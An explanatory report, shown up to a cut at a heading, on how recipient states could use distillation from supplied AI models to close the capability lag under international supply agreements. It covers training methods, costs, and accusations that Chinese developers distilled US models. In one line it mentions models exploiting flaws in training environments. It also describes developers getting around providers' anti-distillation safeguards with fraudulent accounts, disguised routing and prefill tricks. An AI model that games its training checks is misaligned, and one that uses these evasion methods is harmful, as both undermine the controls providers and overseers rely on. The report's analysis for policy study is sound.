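# Distillation from supplied AI models as a way for recipient states to close the capability lag

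## Why would distillation matter in a deal to supply AI?

Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs or judgements of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large systems. Outsiders who can only send a model questions and read its answers can also use it, by collecting enough answers to train a second model with some of the same abilities.

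Distillation by an outsider matters for a type of international agreement that researchers have been sketching for several years. One state, the recipient, gives up developing the most advanced AI, and another country guarantees it access to models in return. Whatever the recipient promises not to build, such as a top-tier model of its own, is the renounced capability. The state or company that supplies the models is the provider. A provider would probably hold back its newest system, out of caution or to keep a lead, so the supplied model (the one the recipient may use) would be some months behind the best. The recipient gets much of the value of advanced AI without paying to develop it, and the provider has one fewer competitor. But the recipient can also train on the supplied model's outputs to develop the capability it renounced.

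No such agreement is in force. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling on nations to agree to the far more basic principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). A few days later, Krasodomski pointed out in *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) that even this would need the support of the US and China.

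### Some technical terms

A modern AI model is a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. To train a model, the developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights step by step until its outputs improve. This takes a great deal of computing power ("compute"), which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually to teach it a particular task or manner, and takes much less time and compute.

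Most customers use an advanced model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to the provider's computers and get answers back. The model's weights, or trained parameters, stay with the provider, which can cut off access at any time. Anyone can download and run the weights of an open-weight model, and no one can recall them after release.

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model being trained is the student. The simplest form requires only API access to the teacher. The student's developer writes a large set of prompts, records the teacher's answers, and fine-tunes the student on them until it answers in much the same way.

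Papers define "frontier model" differently. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) defines frontier systems by ability, as general-purpose AI at the forefront of capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) defines them mainly by training compute, as the models trained with the most compute so far, which may also pose serious risks to national security. The two definitions mostly cover the same systems when models are trained from scratch. A distilled "student" model could meet the first definition but not the second, because it gets some of its ability from a "teacher" model that someone else trained.

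### Where the idea comes from

The proposals borrow from nuclear diplomacy, in which states that renounced the bomb were to get help with civilian nuclear power. O'Keefe's title echoes Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. Under O'Keefe's plan, the US and its allies would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits with other states, and use tools such as export controls to stop non-members from undercutting the arrangement. The benefits would include subsidised access to frontier models, cash, and dedicated capacity for running models. Members would have to accept safety rules but could continue developing AI.

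O'Keefe also warned that a badly designed scheme could let a recipient defect and keep the shared assets, such as compute and model weights. Distillation makes the supplied model's answers another such asset, though a less obvious one. A state that has used the model for two years may have saved billions of answers, and the provider can't take them back if it ends the supply.

Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) argue in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* that if the leading states' commitment to share is credible, a state that is behind may gain more by cutting its own AI investment and enjoying the shared benefits than by entering a risky race. They also describe some models of AI competition in which sharing specific technologies narrows the gap between leader and laggard, giving the laggard a better chance of winning and so more reason to race. Which of these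 effects a supply deal would produce depends partly on distillation. If a recipient can only use the supplied model, the argument that it would cut its own investment looks fairly strong. If it can use the supplied model to build a capable one of its own, the deal starts to resemble the technology sharing that gives laggards more reason to race.

This tension appears in earlier proposals for sharing AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposed an international body to spread access to advanced AI, and mentioned in passing that developers may restrict API access to prevent imitation of their models. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford, makes technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities two pillars of a single scheme.

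Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) comes closest to proposing the full bargain, though its author calls it work in progress and expects many specifics to be wrong. Under the proposal, a US-led coalition would build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. Countries outside the coalition that agree to stop training frontier models would be "in good standing" and would receive cheap but restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the project's equity, and a commitment that coalition members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that refuse would lose all AI-related trade.

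The version with the full treaty text, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, gives the promise a numerical limit. A non-member keeps its good standing if, verifiably, it has not tried to train a model with more than 10^27 FLOP without permission and has not attacked member countries. Belfield puts the training compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a recipient could use fifty times as much and stay within the limit. The draft has no clause on training with the outputs of the supplied models. The project could lower the threshold as algorithms improve, but a state could distil as much as it liked below the threshold without breaking its promise. The draft also sets no supply lag in months. Recipients may buy access to whichever models the project has chosen to open up.

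Belfield's own proposal offers a different inducement, the advanced chips needed for frontier training. An international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would share benefits and check compliance, and only states that met its safeguards could import the best chips. This difference is significant for distillation because under Forethought's draft, only full members could buy frontier chips. A country that stopped training but was not a full member would have access to a teacher model but might not have enough hardware to train a large student. An agreement that combined Belfield's inducement with guaranteed model access would give the recipient both the teacher and the hardware.

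Another group of draft agreements would stop all countries, including the provider, from advancing the AI frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would restrict research that contributes to more capable general models, while allowing safe, narrow ones. Its Article I bans superintelligence itself and takes its form from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains. A related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, commits its parties to seek to preserve access to AI's benefits. Under such agreements, recipients would not lag behind a moving frontier, because the provider would have stopped too. This section is about the unequal bargain, in which the provider keeps developing more capable models.

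Negotiations over access have begun, but without a promise to forgo development. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company suspended access for every customer. Within days G7 leaders were discussing a scheme to let "trusted partners" use advanced US models. The diplomats quoted in *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, said the partners could be countries or companies and mentioned no duty to forgo development. In *Cut Off*, Leicht suggests that US allies offer cheap energy and favourable terms for data centres in exchange for guarantees of access. Leicht would also have them keep some ability to build models themselves in case the guarantees fail, which is nearly the opposite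 of promising to forgo development.

### Two kinds of lag

A deal to supply AI involves two lags. The supply lag is how many months the supplied model is behind the provider's best model. The domestic lag is how far the recipient's own best model is behind the provider's best, counting only models the recipient can build and run by itself.

Take a recipient with a supply lag of 9 months and a domestic lag of 24 (the numbers are invented). Its ministries and firms work every day with a model 9 months old, while its own laboratories could manage only something equivalent to the provider's model of two years ago. Now it distils. Collecting the answers and training the student takes 3 months, during which the provider moves on, and the finished student falls short of its teacher by the equivalent of another 4 months of progress. The new domestic lag is then

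supply lag + time to distil + shortfall of the student = 9 + 3 + 4 = 16 months.

The domestic lag has dropped from 24 months to 16. The supply lag is still 9 months, because distilling the supplied model doesn't give the recipient access to a newer one, which only the provider can grant.

The calculation assumes that the student learns only by imitation and never overtakes its teacher, so a recipient with good research of its own might do better than this. In this example, a state whose own models are 12 months behind would gain nothing from distillation, and one whose models are 7 months behind would have little reason to want the supplied model at all. The states with the most to gain are those that are far behind but have the engineers and chips to train a decent student. Leicht places "fast followers" such as the Chinese company DeepSeek 6 to 9 months behind the frontier and attributes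 part of their success to distillation. That figure is a domestic lag, since these companies train and release their own models.

While the deal works, a recipient state would have little reason to bother with a 16-month-old student model, because it can legally use a 9-month-old supplied one. The domestic lag starts to matter when the supply stops or the state decides to break its promise. A good student model could then shorten the time the state needs to reach the capability it renounced.

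### A lawful recipient and a covert distiller

Nearly all the evidence on distillation by outsiders comes from commercial access, much of it unauthorised, and in particular from the dispute over US companies' accusations that Chinese developers trained on their models without permission. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not offer their main models in China as of January 2025, according to Dennis and colleagues' report. A Chinese developer that wanted answers from these models in bulk therefore had good reason to hide its identity.

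A recipient state has no such need, because the agreement exists to give it access. Distillation could also be hard to detect among the enormous number of ordinary requests from its hospitals, schools, tax offices and software firms, since a request for help with code can be identical to one made to collect training data. The supplied model might run on the recipient's own territory, if the deal included dedicated capacity of the kind O'Keefe lists or data centres of the kind Leicht recommends. If the recipient operated those machines itself, the provider might not see the requests at all. Theft of the model's weights from a local data centre would be a worse problem for the provider, because a state that had the weights would not need to distil the model.

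The recipient therefore has much better access than today's covert distillers, but its commitments constrain it more. A company that breaks a provider's terms of use risks losing its accounts and perhaps being sued. A recipient that breaks an agreement could lose its model access, its AI trade and, under Belfield's scheme, its supply of chips. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds that writers on such agreements expect violations to lead to sanctions or to the UN Security Council, or else imagine signatories holding the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could shut it down. Unlike a company that distils in secret, a recipient may also have agreed to foreign inspections of its data centres. Belfield's agency would eventually audit large data centres, and an audit might find a big training run.

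Still, the provider has less leverage than this suggests. It loses little by banning a suspicious customer, but if it cuts off a recipient state on suspicion, it breaks the guarantee it gave in exchange for the state's restraint and gives that state an excuse to resume development. It would want proof that would convince other governments, and it would need the agreement to forbid distillation, which Forethought's draft doesn't.

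The less a recipient trusts the supply, the more it will probably want to distil. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* describes mid-sized economies as choosing between two dangers. If they adopt US or Chinese systems, the country that controls those systems can restrict service or withhold the best capabilities; if they hold back, they fall behind economically and militarily. A student model that the recipient trains itself is a hedge against the first danger. After users in allied countries lost two frontier models overnight in June 2026, even a government without hostile intentions could want one. A provider that wants less distillation therefore has some reason to make its guarantee hard to revoke, even though the power to revoke it is also its main means of enforcement.

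Whether distillation would undermine such a deal is an empirical question. Answering it requires knowing how much of a teacher's ability passes to a student through the teacher's answers alone, and how much compute and skill the student's developer must still supply. It also requires knowing how many months of domestic lag distillation has removed where outsiders have tried it, and what a state could do with the resulting model that it couldn't already do with the supplied one. If the answers are worrying, the next question is whether a provider could detect distillation within a whole country's lawful traffic, spoil its outputs as training data without spoiling them for the people who rely on them, write a ban that inspectors can check, or compensate by supplying an older model.

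## How does training on another model's outputs transfer its abilities?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one according to those probabilities, and repeats the process with the longer text. The model does everything through these predictions, from translation to writing proofs, so a second model that makes the same predictions in the same situations can do the same things. Distillation trains a student model to approximate a teacher model's predictions, and its variants differ mainly in how much of each prediction the student's developer can see.

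### Matching the teacher's probabilities

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to transfer what a large, slow network had learned to a small, fast one, and they noticed that the probabilities the large network assigns to wrong answers contain useful information. For example, an image classifier might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck and a far smaller one of being a carrot. The ratio between these probabilities reflects what the network has learned about how things look, which the label "BMW" alone doesn't include.

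A network first computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each option $i$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature, normally 1. A higher temperature spreads the probability more evenly. Scores of 5, 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6% at $T = 1$, but 52%, 29% and 19% at $T = 5$. Very small probabilities have almost no effect on training, so Hinton and colleagues raised the temperature of both networks until the teacher's ranking of the unlikely options was large enough to learn from. Written out, their training loss (the quantity that training tries to make small) is

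$$L = (1-w)\,T^2\Big(-\sum_i p_i^{(T)} \log q_i^{(T)}\Big) + w\,\big(-\log q_y^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $p_i^{(T)}$ is the teacher's probability for option $i$ at temperature $T$, and $q_i^{(T)}$ is the student's. The first bracket is smallest when the two match. The second bracket is the ordinary loss for predicting the known correct answer $y$, at temperature 1. The weight $w$ sets the balance between the two brackets. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with a low $w$, which lets the teacher's probabilities dominate. The factor $T^2$ compensates for the higher temperature, which scales the first term's gradient by about $1/T^2$.

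"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. The large network made 67 errors on the test images, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. When the smaller network also had to match the large one's probabilities, at a temperature of 20, it made 74 errors, which closes about nine-tenths of the gap. In another test, the smaller network's training images included no 3s. It still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test images after a single number, its bias against answering "3", was corrected. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the large network gave for images of other digits.

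For a language model, the developer applies the same loss at every token position, across the whole vocabulary. This requires the teacher's probabilities, which most outsiders cannot get.

### Training on text alone

Most APIs return only text. The student's developer can still collect the teacher's answers and minimise the next-token loss:

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

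Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ to $y_n$ are the tokens of the teacher's answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before position $t$. The student, with weights $\theta$, gives probability $p_\theta$ to the token the teacher wrote. The loss is low when the student would probably have written the same answer. Developers use this same loss to fine-tune models on human writing, so a team that can fine-tune a model already has the software to distil one.

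Lambert, in *Lecture 7* of an online course on training language models, shows why training on a teacher model's text transfers its abilities. The student's average next-token loss on that text equals a fixed quantity (the randomness in the teacher's own answers) plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. Only the KL part depends on the student, so reducing the loss moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "therefore" 60% of the time, "so" 30% and "hence" 10%. A developer who can see these probabilities learns them all from one query, while a developer who has only text sees one word and needs many similar examples to estimate the same proportions.

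Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo models, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation in Hinton's strict sense isn't possible through commercial APIs, because they don't return the information it needs. Most of what people now call distillation is training on text that a stronger model wrote. The amount of text used has grown quickly. By Lambert's figures, Alpaca, an early example from 2023, used 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, while OpenThoughts 3, from 2025, used 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens.

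A student model trained only on a teacher's answers can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its factual accuracy, as Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* notes, citing earlier research. Users may then overrate the student, and so might a government assessing its own laboratories' progress.

### Training on reasoning traces

A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Developers usually teach a model to reason this way by reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Each attempt, however long, yields little information, often only whether the answer was right. A teacher's trace can contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, and the next-token loss trains the student on every one.

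*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, compared the two routes using copies of one open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32 billion parameters. The company's researchers put one copy through more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, coding and science problems. They fine-tuned another on outputs from R1, their much larger reasoning model. The scores below are the percentage of problems each copy solved on a single attempt.

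| Test | RL alone | Trained on R1's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

The distilled student scored higher on every test, with the largest margins on AIME and programming. The comparison leaves out the cost of making R1, so it is a poor guide to the cheapest way to create a reasoning model from scratch. It is more relevant to a recipient state, because the provider has already paid for the teacher.

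A student can also improve a great deal on very little data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and got a reasoning trace and answer for each from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking API, which returned its reasoning at the time. They removed badly formatted examples and questions that either of two smaller models could already solve, then sampled across 50 subject areas until they had 1,000. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on these took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. The teacher solved 18 of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. The student solved 8 before fine-tuning and 15 after, and it solved 17 when the researchers also made it keep working by adding the word "Wait" to its reasoning each time it would have stopped.

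Choosing the examples well made a large difference. When Muennighoff and colleagues picked 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, the AIME score fell by around 30 points on average. Using all 59,000 brought no substantial gain over the chosen thousand. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the traces in the final set correct. A thousand examples, nearly half of them wrong, can't have taught the student much new mathematics. More likely, the student learned to work at length and check itself, using knowledge from its original training. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) reports a similar effect. Fine-tuning a Qwen base model on 920 past AIME problems and R1's responses to them could beat using RL alone on the same model.

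More data can still help, despite the small-data results. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, trained on about 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME, well above s1 but below R1's 79.8%.

### The teacher as grader and as writer of tasks

RL needs some way to tell good attempts from bad. A program can check a sum or a piece of code, but no such program exists for an essay, a legal summary or a research plan, so developers often ask another model to judge. The judge might compare two answers and pick the better, or mark one answer against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The developer can use these verdicts directly as rewards or train a separate reward model to predict them. DeepSeek trained a reward model for R1's helpfulness training. It had DeepSeek-V3, an earlier model of its own, compare each pair of answers four times, in random order, and kept the 66,000 pairs with a clear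 winner.

Models are attractive as judges because they are much cheaper than people. Lambert estimates that a human preference judgement costs $1 to $10 or more, and a model's less than a cent. But using a top model as judge throughout a large RL run would still be expensive. R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained only by RL, went through 10,400 steps with 512 attempts in each, or more than five million attempts, some of them tens of thousands of tokens long. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (August 2026), Lambert dismissed the idea that Chinese companies use the strongest US models in this way, arguing that grading is messy, the improvement would be small and the companies couldn't afford it. Subsidised access would reduce the cost for a recipient state, but the judgements would be just as messy.

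The teacher can also write the student's exercises. Given a few examples, it can generate thousands of new prompts, make existing ones harder and filter out the bad ones. For agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks with software tools, an exercise is a whole environment, such as a code repository with a bug in it and tests that pass only when the bug is fixed. The student then trains in that environment by RL and may never train on the teacher's answers. This can make it unclear what counts as distillation. For example, a recipient's engineers might use the supplied model to write ordinary software tests and later train a model against them.

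### Scoring the student's own attempts

A student trained only on its teacher's text learns only from situations the teacher encountered. When it works alone, it makes mistakes the teacher wouldn't have made, and these lead to unfamiliar situations where it is more likely to make another. Lambert uses a result from robotics and other imitation learning to show how errors can compound. If the student errs with a small probability $\epsilon$ per step, the expected damage over $L$ steps can rise in proportion to $\epsilon L^2$, so doubling the task's length can quadruple the expected damage. He calls this an analogy for language models rather than a proof. Training on the student's own attempts reduces the growth to $\epsilon L$.

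On-policy distillation does this. The student writes the answer and the teacher scores it token by token. *On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced a general version and tried it on summarising, translation and reasoning. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives the loss as an average over many questions and answers. For a single answer it is

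$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D\Big(p_T(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t}),\; p_\theta(\cdot \mid x,\, y_{<t})\Big)$$

The symbols mean the same as in the next-token loss, except that the student has now written the $n$ tokens of the answer $y$. At position $t$, $p_T$ and $p_\theta$ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for every possible next token, given the prompt and what the student has written so far. $D$ measures how much these two sets of probabilities differ.

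Thinking Machines, a US AI company, uses a simple version. Each token's score is $\log p_T - \log p_\theta$, the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it minus the logarithm of the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 50% and the teacher would have given it 5%, the score is −2.3 and training makes the token less likely. If the teacher would have given it 80%, the score is +0.47. Thinking Machines compares the method to having a chess coach grade every move, and RL to learning only who won the game.

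On-policy distillation can take much less compute than RL or further training on teacher text. In results from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen team, cited by Thinking Machines, a student already trained on teacher text scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. From that score, RL reached 67.6% in 17,920 chip-hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. In its own trial, Thinking Machines used on-policy distillation to raise an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 60% to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. It estimated that reaching 70% by continuing to train on teacher text would have taken about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much compute, depending on whether one counts the compute used to produce the teacher's text.

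In both trials the teacher and student came from the same model family, and the researchers had full access to the teacher. An outsider would need an API that returns the teacher's probabilities for text the student wrote, not only for the teacher's own answers. The two models must also split text into tokens the same way. Lambert thinks this requirement is part of why the method thrives inside companies that own both models.

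### What each form of supply exposes

How the recipient gets access therefore decides which of these methods it can use.

| Form of supply | What the recipient can collect | What it can do with this |
|---|---|---|
| Text, with reasoning hidden or summarised | Answers, tool calls, verdicts on other text | Train on answers; use the teacher as grader and task writer |
| Text with full reasoning traces | The above, plus the working | Also train on traces |
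| Text with token probabilities | Probabilities for some or all possible tokens at each step | Also match probabilities; distil on-policy if the API will score the student's text |
| Weights | Everything the model computes | Use every method, or run and fine-tune the model itself |

Commercial providers have been moving towards the top of this table. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) reports that early APIs widely offered token probabilities, and that many providers have since restricted them because outsiders could use them to extract information about the model. OpenAI and Anthropic return summaries of their models' reasoning instead of the full traces. Anthropic has also stopped letting users write the opening words of the model's answer, a technique that can help a distiller get around some defences.

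A recipient state could try to negotiate for more informative outputs than it was first offered. It might ask for token probabilities so that a medical regulator can check how confident the model is, or for full reasoning so that courts can audit automated decisions. Both requests are legitimate, but granting them would also make the supplied model a considerably better teacher. Negotiators would have to specify in the agreement which outputs the state receives, since "access to a model" can mean any row of the table.

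### What has changed since 2025

The R1 and s1 experiments date from an earlier period, when reasoning models were new and a student model could make large gains just by learning to reason at length. According to Lambert and Timbers, R1 made large-scale RL the centre of training in 2025, and in 2026 developers began to train many specialist models and merge them into one.

Developers often use distillation to merge specialist models into one. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes it as widely used in training the year's frontier models. In a common pattern, the developer trains separate models by RL for subjects such as mathematics and coding, then has all of them score the attempts of a single general student. The Chinese models MiMo-V2-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro use this kind of on-policy distillation from several teachers. According to Interconnects, Microsoft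 used an older method for MAI-Thinking-1. It trained three specialists by RL, combined them by fine-tuning on their traces, and finished with another round of RL. The developers own the teachers in these examples, so although the recipes are evidence that distillation works well, they are much weaker evidence of what abilities an outsider could copy through an API.

People who build open models tend to be sceptical about how much distillation contributes. In an August 2026 review, Lambert gives no figure for the uplift from an outside teacher, but he says developers use the teacher's text mainly early on, to give a model its first reasoning habits, with datasets on the order of a million prompts. He expects the most benefit when a model enters a field in which the teacher is far ahead, and gives a physics benchmark as an example. After distillation, he writes, there is still "A TON of work"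 before a model performs like GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, two leading Chinese open-weight models. He thinks the share of final performance that comes from distillation is shrinking as developers spend more on reinforcement learning.

Beren, who works at the AI company Zyphra, made much the same case in June 2026. On this view, traces from a stronger model are a "cold start" that gets the student solving some problems, so that RL has successes to reinforce. A developer without a teacher can reach the same point by sampling many answers from its own model and training on the best, but this takes more compute. DeepSeek had already shown that a model can learn to reason without traces when RL alone raised R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

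Lambert and Beren are both writing about Chinese developers that have their own RL programmes. A recipient state that had agreed to stop frontier development might not have one. A larger share of its model's ability would then come from the teacher, but the model would probably be weaker.

This work also found that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, which could matter more to a supply agreement than the first finding. Lambert reports that the teams behind leading open datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest models, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works better. If so, an older supplied model may lose less of its value as a teacher than its age suggests. It also means that open-weight models, whose full traces anyone can obtain, are serious alternatives to the supplied model as a source of training data.

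### What the answers would cost

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counted over 16 million exchanges with its models by three Chinese developers, which is a convenient size for an example. Assume that each exchange produced 4,000 tokens of output and that output costs $25 per million tokens:

16 million × 4,000 = 64 billion tokens

64,000 million tokens × $25 per million = $1.6 million

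Both assumptions could be far off. Interconnects guesses at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, and at the same price, 16 million exchanges of that length would cost $4 million to $10 million. The calculation also ignores input charges, which can be substantial when an agent works through long files. Even so, all of these amounts are small for a government. A covert distiller's cost is presumably higher, since it must keep replacing accounts and may lose much of what it tries to collect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent.

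Good prompts may be harder to get than answers. Libon and colleagues treat the number of distinct prompts as a separate limit on an attacker, because writing useful ones at scale is expensive, and Lambert says that getting them is now often the hardest part. A recipient state has an advantage here that no covert distiller can match, because its engineers, doctors and civil servants write real prompts at work all day. If the country sent 10 million requests a day (an invented figure) through a government gateway that kept copies, it would collect 16 million exchanges in under two days at no extra cost. Most would be too easy or repetitive to be worth training on, but s1 needed only 1,000 of the 59,000 questions it started with.

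Training on the answers also takes little compute. A common rule of thumb is six FLOP per parameter per token, so one pass over 64 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter student takes about 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP. At a realistic H100 speed of 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, that is around 19,000 chip-hours, or less than a day on a thousand chips. That compute is about 1/37,000 of the 10^27 FLOP that Forethought's draft treaty would allow a country in good standing.

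### What the student still needs

Training on a teacher's outputs depends on a strong base model, one that has already learned language, facts and code from trillions of tokens. DeepSeek's students show how much the base matters. With the same teacher, students built on Qwen models scored 28.9% on AIME 2024 with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. A student built on Meta's Llama scored only 70.0% with 70 billion parameters, so being more than twice the size of the 32-billion Qwen student did not make up for a base less suited to the task.

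Distillation is a poor way to fill gaps in the base model's knowledge. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (He et al., 2026) found that matching a teacher's probabilities from the start of training improved both reasoning and factual recall. In mid-training, a later stage that concentrates on selected material, the same method still improved reasoning but made factual recall worse. A state could avoid the expense of building a base model by downloading an open-weight one, as the s1 team did, but its student model would then depend on how good the available open models were and on whether their developers kept releasing them.

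Computing power is the next constraint, mostly on the RL that follows fine-tuning. Interconnects notes that most of the compute in RL goes to generating the student's own attempts, which another model's text can't replace. The 19,000 chip-hours above would be only about enough for the RL that the Qwen team did on one small model, which took 17,920. If an agreement supplied a model but withheld advanced chips, the recipient could therefore collect outputs and fine-tune on them, but would be much less able to do RL, which now produces the largest gains.

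The recipient would also need people who have done this before. Some teachers make a student worse for reasons that are hard to predict, and Interconnects calls fitting a teacher's outputs into a training pipeline "fundamentally a research problem". Beren lists other difficulties with RL: building varied practice environments, stopping the model from exploiting flaws in them, and coping with unreliable checks on its answers. DeepSeek-AI's researchers had no success with RL on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters before they moved to larger ones, and they abandoned two other approaches. A recipient that closed its laboratories to honour the agreement would gradually lose the staff who know how to deal with such failures, unless it kept them working on models below the permitted limit.

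## What have Chinese developers been accused of, and on what evidence?

Almost everything publicly known about large-scale distillation by outsiders comes from one dispute. Since January 2025, US AI companies, joined later by the US government, have accused a growing number of Chinese developers of training on American models' outputs without permission. Most of the evidence is in the US companies' logs, which others can't inspect, although Chinese papers and patents confirm some of the allegations.

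### Suspicions about DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. Soon afterwards, OpenAI and its partner Microsoft began investigating whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that both companies claimed DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on ChatGPT, which would help explain how it built the model with so little money and hardware. Some developers later suspected that DeepSeek had also used Google's Gemini models to train an updated R1, released in mid-2025.

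Some people in Washington now treat the R1 allegation as settled. In written testimony for a House hearing in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood called it the first highly publicised distillation attack and pointed to a DeepSeek paper on how external data had improved the model. This is weak evidence, because "external data" covers much more than the outputs of US models, and any recent web crawl will contain a good deal of ChatGPT's writing even if nobody set out to distil it.

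OpenAI made a more specific case on 12 February 2026, in a memo to the House select committee on China. It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on US companies' capabilities (quoted in Taipei Times, 2026) and said it had detected new, disguised methods of evading its defences. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* reports that OpenAI had linked accounts to DeepSeek employees. In passages quoted by Just Security, OpenAI alleged that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically for distillation, and had got round its access restrictions by using third-party routers to hide the source of their requests. OpenAI said the activity it saw came mostly from China and occasionally from Russia.

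If OpenAI is right, DeepSeek staff were collecting outputs in bulk. That would not show which model, if any, DeepSeek trained on them. A provider can log every request and answer, but it normally cannot see what the customer does with the answers.

### Anthropic's first disclosure

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models), of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to query its Claude models. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, each a request and the model's reply: over 13 million for MiniMax, over 3.4 million for Moonshot and over 150,000 for DeepSeek. It gave no dates for these counts, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

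DeepSeek, the best known of the three, therefore accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. Its 150,000 exchanges are fewer than the about 800,000 examples on which it trained its own student models, though the s1 team got a large gain from only 1,000. Anthropic also said that some of DeepSeek's requests used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning, and that others asked for inoffensive versions of replies to politically sensitive questions, probably so that DeepSeek could train its own models to steer away from censored subjects. Moonshot and MiniMax were more interested in coding and the use of software tools.

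Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign to a company with high confidence. It used internet addresses, request metadata and details of the accounts' infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. The DeepSeek accounts sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used the metadata to trace them to specific researchers. In Moonshot's case, metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. Anthropic detected that campaign while it was still running, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

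Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Metadata that leads to a named researcher is hard to explain away unless someone forged it. Agreement with a product roadmap is weaker evidence, as is a quick switch to a better model, which an ordinary customer might also make. The case for distillation rather than just heavy use depends mostly on the requests, which Anthropic describes as huge numbers of near-identical prompts aimed at a few valuable skills. Anthropic published one prompt that approximates these requests, but it did not publish the logs. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

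### The dispute reaches governments

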